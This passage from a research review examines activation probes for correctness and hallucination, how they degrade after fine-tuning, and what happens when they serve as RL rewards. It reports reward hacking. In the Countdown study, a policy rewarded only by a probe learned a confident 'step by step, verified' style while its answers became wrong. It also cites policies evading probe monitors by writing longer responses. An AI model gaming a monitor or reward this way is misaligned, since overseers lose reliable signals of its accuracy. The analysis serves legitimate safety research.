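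In another study that Bottman and Oblomkov cite, Nabi found that reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction while refitted probes remained accurate. A rotation may damage a frozen probe more than a uniform shift would, because it can change the order of the scores. Suppose right answers produce the activations (1, 0) and wrong answers (−1, 0), and a probe reads only the first number. If training changes these to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe gives every answer the same score, while a new probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly.

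Smaller rotations may do little harm. In one of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs, the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. If the probe had pointed exactly along the original difference, and the size of the difference and the noise had stayed the same, the rotation would have reduced AUROC to about 0.77. A fitted probe usually points in a somewhat different direction, because fitting also accounts for how activations vary within each group. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

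### Refitted hallucination probes after fine-tuning

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on hallucination probes in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. They fine-tuned three models on the question-answering datasets TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which test factual recall, and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. They used three types of adapter and fitted a new linear probe to each resulting model, so this is a test at level 2. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong before fine-tuning, then the range across the three adapters after it.

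| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.809 → 0.850–0.864 | 0.867 → 0.867–0.868 | 0.856 → 0.865–0.868 |
| NQ-Open | 0.753 → 0.706–0.744 | 0.775 → 0.723–0.728 | 0.760 → 0.727–0.752 |
| SQuAD | 0.710 → 0.717–0.779 | 0.781 → 0.745–0.760 | 0.736 → 0.737–0.746 |

The probes improved on TriviaQA, though hardly at all for Mistral, and got worse on NQ-Open in all nine cases. Results on SQuAD varied by model. Since Hu and colleagues refitted every probe, a change of direction can't explain the decline on NQ-Open. The activations may have carried less linear information about correctness, or the remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect, because each probe classified its own model's new answers. However, accuracy on NQ-Open rose by only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points, so the balance of right and wrong answers changed little.

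Methods that use only the model's outputs often improved more after fine-tuning. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, samples several answers and counts how many support the main one. For Mistral on TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 0.797 to about 0.90, which overtook the probe's steady 0.87 or so. Hu and colleagues link the gain to less variation in the length of the sampled answers, and they do not interpret it as the model becoming more aware of its own errors. A developer who refits a probe after fine-tuning should check whether it still beats these simpler methods.

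### What a refit costs

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, and for self-knowledge the old labels may be out of date. A harmful text is harmful whichever model processes it, so researchers can run old labelled texts through an updated model and fit a new harmfulness probe to the resulting activations. But training can change what a model knows. If its success rate on a question rises from 20% to 80%, the old P(IK) label of 0.2 is wrong, and a developer has to sample new answers from the updated model and check them. For a correctness probe, the labels on old answers remain valid, but those answers may not be representative of what the updated model writes.

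Duan repaired the safety probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a mapping from the new activations to the old ones. The original probe then reads the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases in which a probe had become stale, though the standard was fairly lenient, since a probe had to regain only half of its lost AUROC or end above 0.70. The personal-information probes, which had degraded most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. In image models trained on a series of tasks, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that a similar linear mapping restored most of the probes' performance but usually not all of it.

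This repair could make a P(IK) probe less accurate. The mapping is meant to reproduce the old model's activations, so it could restore the score of 0.2 for a question that the new model gets right 80% of the time. The repaired probe would then predict whether the old model would answer correctly. Only new labels can show whether this has happened.

The number of labels a probe needs depends on the property it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, fitted probes to conversations written by language models. Ranking largely stopped improving after 110 to 170 examples for high-stakes situations and usually after 110 to 350 for harmful replies. Probes for whether a reply follows instructions needed at least 350. These numbers differed mainly because training on one kind of example helped more with other kinds for some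 properties than for others. Within a single kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 examples were typically enough for half of the possible gain, whatever the property.

Self-knowledge is probably among the more demanding properties, because Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) transferred unevenly between tasks. A developer would then need new examples from each kind of task the model performs. With 30 sampled answers per question, as in their original method, 350 questions would require 10,500 checks. These are easy when a program or an answer key can do the checking, but much harder for long answers that need a web search for every name and date.

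If the old probe still ranks answers as well as it did before, a developer can keep it and use new labels only to correct its scale. Checking the correction with a reliability diagram of ten bins, each holding 100 answers, takes 1,000 labelled answers, and the standard error of the measured accuracy in each bin can still be as high as 0.05. The developer would have to collect a new set of labels after each further round of training.

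## A correctness probe as the only reward

Ordinary training can make a probe less accurate by accident, but training on the probe's score rewards the model for exploiting the probe's mistakes. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown study is a useful example because we can use its verifier to measure exactly how far the probe's score is from the truth.

### The probe before the reward runs

Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had learned Countdown by imitating example solutions. They trained it for 100 steps with the verifier as the reward, then fitted their main probe to the resulting model. The probe reads layer 16 at the marker that closes the model's reasoning, just before the model writes its answer.

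On 406 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, while a probe that read random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.56. An older probe, fitted to the fine-tuned model, still worked well after verifier training, with an AUROC of 0.953.

The next table shows what the probe could do without any further training.

| Use of the probe | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 responses | 0.549 | 0.670 |
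| Resample until a response scores above 0.95, up to 16 times | 0.549 | 0.675 |
| Choose among several answers within one response | 0.574 | 0.661 |
| Answer only about half of the time | 0.549 | 0.980 |

Resampling used 6.3 responses per problem on average, which took about 60% less computation than generating 16. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model gave similar results. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.974, and choosing the best of 16 responses raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

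A high AUROC doesn't guarantee gains like these. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-3B on harder maths problems and also got an AUROC of about 0.95. When they used it to choose among 12 responses, accuracy was 62%, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Countdown may suit a probe unusually well, because the model can test an equation while it reasons, and the activations at the end may reflect whether the test succeeded.

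Yeung and Ramaswamy also checked whether the model kept a right answer internally after writing a wrong one. In 490 responses, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. A separate probe, which read the activations just before each answer, averaged 0.86 at the first answer and 0.15 at the last. Responses that were wrong throughout averaged 0.09 at the last answer. The activations had apparently changed along with the answer, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge that a developer could recover.

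### Two runs with the probe as the reward

In the reward runs, the probe's estimated probability of a right answer was the whole reward. The verifier's results were logged but did not affect training. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as giving the policy "gradient access" to the probe, but the score was detached, so no gradient flowed through it. The probe's weights stayed fixed, and the reader copy was frozen, though they periodically replaced it with the latest policy.

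Run A started from the verifier-trained model, and run B from the fine-tuned model. Both lasted 100 steps.

| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run A: gap | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier | Run B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
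| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The delay in run A would have made the problem easy to miss. At step 20 the average score almost matched the verifier, so a developer who checked average calibration then would have thought the probe had improved. Forty steps later it was overconfident by more than half. In run B the probe scored answers too high from the start, and most of the damage to its calibration happened within 20 steps.

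The figures that Yeung and Ramaswamy call verifier accuracy are probably average verifier scores, which would make the real accuracy lower. The verifier gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 for an unreadable one. If every wrong answer earned 0.1, a final average of 0.321 would mean that 24.6% of answers were right, and an average of 0.166 would mean 7.3%. Separate tests of the final models closely match this, with 23.6% and 7.3% of first answers right. Run A therefore ended with about a quarter of its answers right, rather than a third.

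With these corrected figures, the average score exceeded accuracy by about 0.74 in run A and 0.92 in run B. ECE can't be smaller than this difference, so the scores had become useless as probabilities. Even answers with very high scores were mostly wrong. When scores average 0.99 and none can exceed 1, at most about 10% of answers can score below 0.9. The accuracy of answers scoring above 0.9 was therefore at most 0.073/0.9, or about 8%, in run B, and at most 27% in run A.

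The probe may still have ranked right answers above wrong ones, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report its AUROC after the reward runs.

The separate tests also provide a control for run B. From the same fine-tuned model, 100 steps with the verifier as the reward raised the accuracy of first answers from 29% to 55%, whereas 100 steps with the probe lowered it to 7%. By the same measure, run A lost 31 points. (The study's headline losses of 25 and 22 points come from different measures, the training log for run A and the separate test for run B.)

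The KL penalty could do little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a KL divergence of 1 reduced the reward by only 0.001, while the policy could gain about 0.5 from the probe.

### Style without arithmetic

Yeung and Ramaswamy think the probe was partly detecting a style of reasoning. In the responses they used to fit it, right answers tended to follow orderly reasoning with phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". They think the policy then learned to write in this style without doing the arithmetic.

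To measure the style, they counted how many of seven kinds of marker each response contained, such as numbered steps, the word "therefore" and claims to have verified the result. They compared 8,000 responses from the verifier-trained model with 8,000 from the model at the end of run B.

| Measure | Verifier-trained model | End of run B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of markers, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
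| Responses with at least three markers | 15% | 100% |
| Wrong responses with at least three markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

One problem was to make 62 from the numbers 97, 11 and 46. The verifier-trained model correctly answered 97 − 46 + 11. The run B model began with "Let me analyze this step by step" and ended with (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. On another problem, the run B model used all four numbers correctly but reached 84 when the target was 25.

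This is a causal Goodhart effect. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gives independent evidence that style can be separated from correctness on this task. Models that first imitated examples of checking and backtracking improved more in later reinforcement learning, even when the solutions in those examples were wrong.

The evidence that style caused the collapse is incomplete, though. The table compares two different models, and run B didn't start from the verifier-trained one. The drop in correlation is also partly arithmetic, because a count that is high in every response can vary less with correctness. A more direct test would be to rewrite wrong solutions in the favoured style and see whether their scores rise.

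The marker phrases can't have been the probe's main source of information either, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in correctness, far too little to explain an AUROC of 0.98. But even a small dependence on style may ruin a reward if style is the easiest thing for the policy to change.

Run A is harder to explain. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that its policy learned to ramble and give many answers, while run B's policy gave one. But the probe reads activations at the end of the reasoning, and those can't depend on text the model writes later, so extra answers after that point can't have raised the score. Either something in the reasoning raised it, or the activations of the reloaded reader copy changed.

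The contrast with the probe's test results suggests that developers should worry about the pattern of a probe's errors as well as their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

### Steering before and after

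Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training on the score had changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. They took about 97 partly written responses, pushed the activations along that direction at the end of the reasoning, and let the model finish. For comparison, they pushed the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

They ran this test on the verifier-trained model and on the model at the end of run A. On the second model they also tried a control direction, taken from a probe that reads phrases such as "this works". This direction also predicts correctness but is almost perpendicular to the rewarded direction. The table gives accuracy after steering along each direction minus accuracy after steering in a random one.

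| Strength | Rewarded direction, before run A | Rewarded direction, after run A | Control direction, after run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.072 | +0.041 | −0.016 |
| 1 | +0.021 | +0.083 | −0.015 |
| 2 | −0.031 | −0.052 | 0.000 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimization turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it. I don't think the numbers support this. A difference of 0.083 is about 8 of 97 responses, and the test before run A had produced a difference of 0.072 with the opposite sign, which they treated as noise. Doubling the strength also reversed the effect.

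Most of the 0.083 comes from the drop in accuracy when steering along the random direction. Without steering, the run A model was 23.7% accurate. Steering along the rewarded direction raised accuracy by 1.6 points to 25.3%, while steering along the random direction lowered it by 6.7 points to 17.0%. The rewarded direction may have become less harmful to steer along than a random one, or the result could be chance.

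Yuan and colleagues found similarly small effects in models not trained on a probe's score. Steering away from their error direction improved accuracy by at most 4 points. The steering strength that produced this gain in a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 6 points in a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

A developer who has a verifier can use the probe alongside it. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways of doing this, each for 100 steps from the fine-tuned model. In one, the reward was the verifier's score *v* multiplied by the probe's score *p*:

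$$r = v \times p$$

The reward is the product of *v* and the probe's score, *p*. A right answer has *v* = 1, so its reward is *p*. A wrong answer has *v* of at most 0.1, and *p* can't exceed 1, so its reward can't exceed 0.1. If the probe's score were the only reward, a wrong answer scoring 0.99 would beat a right one scoring 0.80. Multiplying by *v* reduces the wrong answer's reward to at most 0.099 and leaves the right answer's at 0.80.

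Even with the cap, the reward puts some pressure on style. A correct answer in the favoured style gets a higher reward than a correct answer in a plain one. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the attempt with the highest probe score still gets the highest reward, though the rewards differ by at most 0.1. A training method that divides rewards by their spread within each group, as some versions of GRPO do, would magnify those differences and weaken the cap's protection.

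In the other design, the model wrote eight responses to each problem and learned from only the four with the highest probe scores. The verifier still supplied the reward for those four. The next table compares both designs with ordinary verifier training.

| Training | Accuracy of first answer | Average answers per response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 0.583 | 1.83 |
| Verifier times probe | 0.611 | 2.32 |
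| Probe selects four of eight | 0.598 | 0.91 |

Neither design caused a collapse, but neither clearly improved accuracy. The gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points look significant if all 8,000 responses are treated as independent, but not if the analysis uses one response per problem. The second analysis is safer because responses to the same problem resemble one another.

Yeung and Ramaswamy regard the halving of answers per response as the selector's clearest benefit, because the model now commits to an answer early. But an average of 0.91 answers per response also means that at least 9% of responses contained none. In related runs, their training software cut off every response after its first answer. If it did so here too, training never acted on the later answers, and their number changed as a side effect.

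The researchers conclude that a probe is safer the less it influences the policy's training. Their experiments can't rule out the simpler explanation that keeping the verifier prevented failure, because both successful designs kept it and both failed runs left it out. The researchers also don't report the probe's calibration after the successful runs. Rewarding right answers for their style could lead the policy to write wrong answers in the same style, which would inflate the probe's scores even if accuracy held up.

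*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) tested a related design on larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its probe detects padding that a model writes after settling on an answer, not correctness. A response kept its verifier reward only if its padding score was below a threshold. The probe read a frozen copy of the starting model.

On programming problems, the share of responses the probe marked as padded fell from 27% to 8%. A separate language model that was not given the probe's scores also rated more of the responses as free of padding, 73% compared with 49%. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 before and after training. Accuracy rose from 78% to 83% on school maths but fell from 21% to 18% in the final programming test. With one run per condition, either change could be chance.

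### The probe as a baseline

Yeung and Ramaswamy also designed a method in which the policy gains nothing on average from a higher score. They wrote the code but did not run the experiment. It builds on their training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) describes in detail. In RLOO, the average reward of the other responses serves as a baseline, which training subtracts from each reward to reduce the random variation in the updates. The proposed change replaces the other responses' rewards with their probe scores:

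$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Here *r* is the verifier's reward, *p* is the probe's score, *G* is the number of responses, and *A* is the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a response.

Suppose four responses have probe scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the second is wrong and earns 0.1. Its advantage is 0.1 minus the average of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, or about −0.33. If the policy rewrites that response in a style that scores 0.9, its advantage stays at −0.33, because its own score doesn't enter the calculation. The other three responses now have higher baselines, but this has no effect on average. For any baseline *b* that doesn't depend on the response *y*,

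$$\mathbb{E}_y\bigl[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A bad probe can still slow learning. If it scores every response 0.99, every wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.89 and every right one gets only 0.01. The updates still point in the right direction on average, but vary more from batch to batch.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and a linear probe applied to one sets the baseline for the other. The probe estimates the model's average success on the prompt, much as P(IK) does, and is refit at every step using the verifier's results.

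Across 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 with this method and 56.4 with RLOO using the same number of responses. The OLMo model averaged 49.9 with this method and 48.3 with RLOO. The probe's estimates remained about equally accurate throughout Qwen3-4B's training, although a frozen probe might not have done as well.

Choi and colleagues also tried setting each response's baseline with a probe that read that same response. The average across seven maths benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7. This may be because each response's advantage is then *r* − *p*, its reward minus its probe score, so training favours responses that the probe scores low. A perfect correctness probe would be useless here because it would cancel the reward completely.

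### Limits of the Countdown experiment

The reward results come from two runs of one small model on one task, in a student project. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the runs at 1.5 billion parameters, and they used a single training algorithm with a very weak KL penalty. The collapse was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but its speed and the exact style the policy adopted could easily differ with another model, task or training setup.

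Reloading the reader copy is a more serious complication, because changes in the activations may have caused some of the rise to 0.99. Run B's responses clearly changed too, but the study doesn't show how much of the rise this explains. Scoring the final responses with the original reader copy would separate the two causes. If they still scored 0.99, the new text would account for the whole increase.

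Nobody has yet tested whether a better probe would have prevented the collapse. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same neutral prose and fitting a new probe to them, so that style no longer predicts the label. That probe might have a lower AUROC on ordinary responses and still make a better reward. But the policy could still find another correlate of the label that the rewriting left.

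## Hallucination probes as the reward

A short program can check a Countdown solution, so Yeung and Ramaswamy could have trained their model without a probe. Checking the facts in a long answer may take dozens of web searches, so a probe that takes little compute is much more attractive as a reward. In the main experiment of this kind, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to repair its own false claims. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, and nothing like the Countdown collapse occurred.

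### Labels and probes

Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from the dataset Obeso and colleagues used for their hallucination probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out every checkable claim and looked it up on the web twice. If its two verdicts differed, the claim counted as having insufficient information. This produced about 5 million labelled claims, roughly 65 per answer. Gemini found support for 65% of them and marked 23% as unsupported.

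The researchers also needed examples of good and bad repairs. They showed Gemma each unsupported claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim in a student's answer, and asked it to keep, retract or correct the claim. A retraction only has to withdraw the false part, whereas a correction has to replace it with something true. Gemma kept 39% of these false claims, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded 69% of the retractions as good, but found that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

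They used these labels to fit four probes to the starting model's activations.

| Probe | What it estimates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | Monitoring |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the false part of a claim | Reward |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding another | Reward |

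The localization probe is a small transformer, and the others are attention probes like the one Boppana and colleagues used. None of them is linear. On new answers from the starting model, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

### How a repair earns its reward

At each training step, the policy writes long answers, and the monitoring probes flag claims that score at least 0.7. In a separate prompt, the policy then makes 32 attempts to repair each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each attempt, and the retraction or correction probe scores the copy's activations. The score is detached, so only the text of a repair can raise it. The long answers receive no reward, so making fewer claims doesn't directly increase the policy's reward.

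The starting model also judges the text of each attempt, without a probe, checking whether it is legible and specific and does what it is supposed to do. The main text of *Features as Rewards* describes the reward as the product of these judgments and the probe's score, but the detailed rules work more like a series of checks that an attempt must pass.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
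| Vague, mentions the grading set-up, or performs the wrong action | 0 |
| Correction that passes every check | Probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction that fails only a stricter test of how specific it is | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction that passes every check | 0.65 × (probe's score − λ), with the bracket limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |

The penalty λ goes up when more than 40% of the repairs are retractions and down when fewer are. If λ is 0.2 and the probe's score is 0.9, a retraction receives a reward of 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46, while a fully specific correction with the same score receives 0.9.

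This penalty seems to have mattered a lot. The next table shows what happened to the hallucinations that the monitor caught. The policy made one attempt at each repair, and the results are averaged over three random seeds.

| Training step | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 53% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 52% |

Within 60 steps, the policy had learned to retract. Further training didn't increase the total, but it replaced some retractions with corrections, which are more useful to the reader. Without λ, the policy might have kept retracting almost everything.

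### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts. Their counts of unsupported claims show how much each part contributed.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
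| After allowing for the effect of the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

In the last step, the system repairs about 3.1 false claims per answer but also retracts or alters 0.9 claims that were right.

The largest contribution comes from the effect of a repair on the text that follows it. After a repair, the model continues from text in which it has just admitted a mistake, and it makes fewer false claims. It also makes slightly fewer claims overall (59 per answer instead of 63), which could explain about one of the six hallucinations that disappear at this stage.

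Much of this benefit doesn't require training. When the starting model wrote the repairs, the same monitoring and insertion reduced hallucinations by 31%, so training accounts for about 27 of the 58 percentage points. The final system also writes 32 attempts at each repair and keeps one, but with a single attempt the reduction was still about 57%.

The 58% counts a retracted claim as removed, even though the reader doesn't learn the right answer. In one example, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission blocked the deal in 2019. The policy then retracted the claim, saying it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and advising the user to check the source. Gemini graded this retraction as correct. Of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, the full system fixed 22%, correctly retracted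 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Inserting repairs also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy wrongly retracted its claim that the case existed. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

The 10-point reduction without any repairs is the most surprising part of the result, because the reward never applied to ordinary answers. The trained model made about as many claims as before, 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. The model also does not seem to have become much vaguer, for example by naming a decade instead of a year. In a blind comparison that took specificity into account, Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 cases.

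Nobody knows why learning to repair claims made the first draft more accurate. At step 60, when the policy mostly retracted, its ordinary answers contained as many hallucinations as at the start. The improvement came later, as the policy learned to make corrections. Supervised fine-tuning on the data used to fit the two reward probes did not reduce hallucinations in ordinary answers. Monitoring the fine-tuned model and inserting repairs reduced hallucinations by 39%, though Prasad and colleagues tested that model with only one seed.

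Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics results are weak evidence, because the starting model scored only 23% on MATH in these tests, compared with 84% in Google's published results. Tests that understate the model's ability this much could also fail to detect a decline.

A more serious limitation is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. The reward probes learned to imitate Gemini's grades. If Gemini accepts some kinds of bad repair, training can make those repairs more common, and Gemini will then grade them as successes. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. Having people, or an unrelated model, grade a sample of the final repairs would be a fairly easy way to test for this problem.

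### Whether the monitoring probes still worked

The policy has to repair the claims that the monitoring probes flag, but the probes' scores are not part of the reward. The probes read the frozen copy's activations during training and the trained policy's activations in the final tests, with the same threshold of 0.7. In the table below, recall is the share of hallucinations that the probes flagged, and precision is the share of flagged claims that were hallucinations. The figures for the starting model are calculated from the paper's counts per answer.

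| Setting | Recall before training | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs kept separate from the answer | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Repairs inserted into the answer | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

When the repairs stayed out of the answer, the monitor worked almost as well as before at its old threshold. This is a stronger result than a stable AUROC, which measures only ranking. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, the ranking held up but the old threshold no longer worked.

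Inserting the trained policy's repairs lowered recall by 6 points. The repairs may have prevented the more obvious mistakes later in the answer and left ones that are harder to detect. Or the inserted text may have changed the activations. Running the starting model on the same finished answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

Training had a much larger effect on what the model did after a false alarm. When the monitor flagged a correct claim, the starting model kept it 37% of the time, whereas the trained policy almost never did. The reward explains this well, since it gives nothing for keeping a claim and at least 0.1 for any correction that passes the text checks. Prasad and colleagues had also fitted the reward probes only to repairs of false claims, so their training data contained no examples in which changing the claim was the mistake.

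The trained policy therefore treats every alarm as justified. Little self-knowledge may have been lost, because the starting model's decisions to keep claims were almost unrelated to whether the claims were correct. It had kept 39% of the false claims in the training data and about the same share of the correct claims here. But the system now depends entirely on the monitor to protect correct claims, and a developer who lowered the threshold to catch more hallucinations would damage more correct claims.

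### Whether the reward probes still worked

The condition of the reward probes matters more here because they were the target of training. Prasad and colleagues tested them on the trained policy by choosing one of 32 attempts at each repair. They first determined whether more of the attempts were retractions or corrections, then chose the attempt of the more common kind that the probe scored highest. They did this once with the probes reading the starting model and once with the probes reading the trained policy.

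| Reader copy | Fixed | Correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Trained policy | 22.9% | 32.4% |

The main text describes this as a test on one seed, though the full results list three seeds, which agree closely. A developer can therefore run the probes on the trained policy without keeping a second 12-billion-parameter model in memory.

This test might miss even a large decline in the probes' ability to read the trained policy, because selection raised the success rate only slightly. A single attempt without selection succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 55% for selected attempts. Part of that gain of about 3 points could come from the vote, which doesn't use the probe.

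The same selection method helped far more before training, when it raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. The smaller gain after training could be harmless. If training has made most attempts good and similar to one another, selecting among them makes less difference, just as AUROC can fall in the ideal case while calibration stays perfect. But the gain would also shrink if the policy had learned to write bad repairs that score as highly as good ones.

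A reliability diagram for the probes after training would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper's diagrams all use data from the starting model. The paper also doesn't compare the average probe score with Gemini's success rate during training, the comparison that exposed the Countdown collapse. If the final attempts averaged 0.9 while 52% of them succeeded, the probes would be overconfident by almost 0.4, even though the policy had become three times as good at repairing claims. Training on the score clearly improved the model's behaviour, but we don't know whether the score can still be read as a probability.

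### Why the policy did not collapse

In its announcement of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire credits the frozen copy, which means training does not directly reward the model for disguising its activations. The company reports that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations".

That is a plausible explanation of why the probes still worked on the trained policy. It also fits Fel and colleagues' harmfulness probe, which still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after they used it as a reward. But it doesn't explain why the repairs improved. The Countdown score was detached too, and policies exploited Gao and colleagues' reward models even though those were frozen.

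The two experiments differ in many other ways.

| | Countdown | *Features as Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Reader copy | Periodically replaced with the latest policy | Starting model throughout |
| Probe | Linear, reads one token | Attention, reads the whole repair |
| Labelled examples | About 6,500 responses at most | 489,260 corrections and 138,498 retractions |
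| Task | Solve a whole puzzle | Repair one claim, in about 180 tokens |
| Other parts of the reward | None | Checks on legibility, specificity and action |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The amount of training can't easily explain the difference. Gemma's training ran for 360 steps with 32,768 attempts per step, almost 12 million in total. Yeung and Ramaswamy's standard set-up used 128 responses per step, or 12,800 over 100 steps. But their learning rate was ten times higher and their KL penalty was weaker, so their policy may still have moved further from its starting point.

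The changing reader copy can't be the whole explanation either, because the Countdown policy's solutions really did become much worse.

The type of probe may matter too. Wong and colleagues trained models with monitors for reward hacking and found that probes reading only the last token, or a plain average over all tokens, were very sensitive to response length, and policies easily evaded them as responses grew longer. An attention probe was more robust. The Countdown probe read one token, whereas Goodfire's reward probes could use the names and dates anywhere in a repair.

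The failed examples used to fit the probes look especially important. About 417,000 corrections in the training set failed, and in most of them Gemma had tried to correct the claim but missed the actual error. These failures came from the same model and prompt as the successes, and many were probably just as fluent and confident. A probe that relied on a confident tone would have done badly on them. In Countdown, by contrast, style helped predict which answers were right.

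The task may have helped even more, because it offered an honest way to earn a high reward. A model that lacks the right fact can retract the claim, and about 88% of the claims the monitor flags are false. A small model that can't solve a Countdown problem has no similar option, so imitating a good solution may be the easiest way to raise its score. The jump in correct retractions by step 60 supports this explanation, because the policy first learned an easy behavior that Gemini also judged to be good.

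The additional checks on the text probably prevented some failures, such as gibberish or very long repairs. The 0.95 limit also removes any reward for pushing a score to an extreme. But these checks don't test whether a correction is true. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written judgment of its repairs as the reward, and the trained policy hallucinated more than before. Prasad and colleagues think this happened because the judge was poor at telling good repairs from bad ones. They didn't repeat the experiment with the final method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

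The repairs also show some signs of a common style. Of the first 17 randomly chosen examples in the paper, 11 are corrections, and nine of those deny that something exists, usually before making a more general statement. One replaces an invented study with the remark that numerous studies support the idea, which Gemini graded as fixed. Another denies that Marc Maron has published a book, although he has published several. This pattern may come from the prompt or the starting model. If training strengthened it, the policy may have learned a mild version of the shortcut that ruined the Countdown runs.

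These explanations are inferences, because no experiment has varied the differences one at a time. The most informative ablation would repeat the Gemma training without retractions, so that the policy could earn a reward only by supplying a fact. If the probe's scores then rose while Gemini's grades fell, the honest option of retracting had been preventing that divergence. Two further runs could each make one change, with one removing the text checks and the other periodically reloading the reader copy. Each run should record the probe's average score and the share of repairs that an independent grader accepts.

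### Other rewards for factuality

No independent group appears to have replicated *Features as Rewards*, and Goodfire's announcement calls the evidence that its probes survived training "only a first data point". Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar experiment, in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*. They trained a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which answers questions from supplied documents. It uses separate adapters on the same frozen language model to rewrite the question, select the documents, and write the answer.

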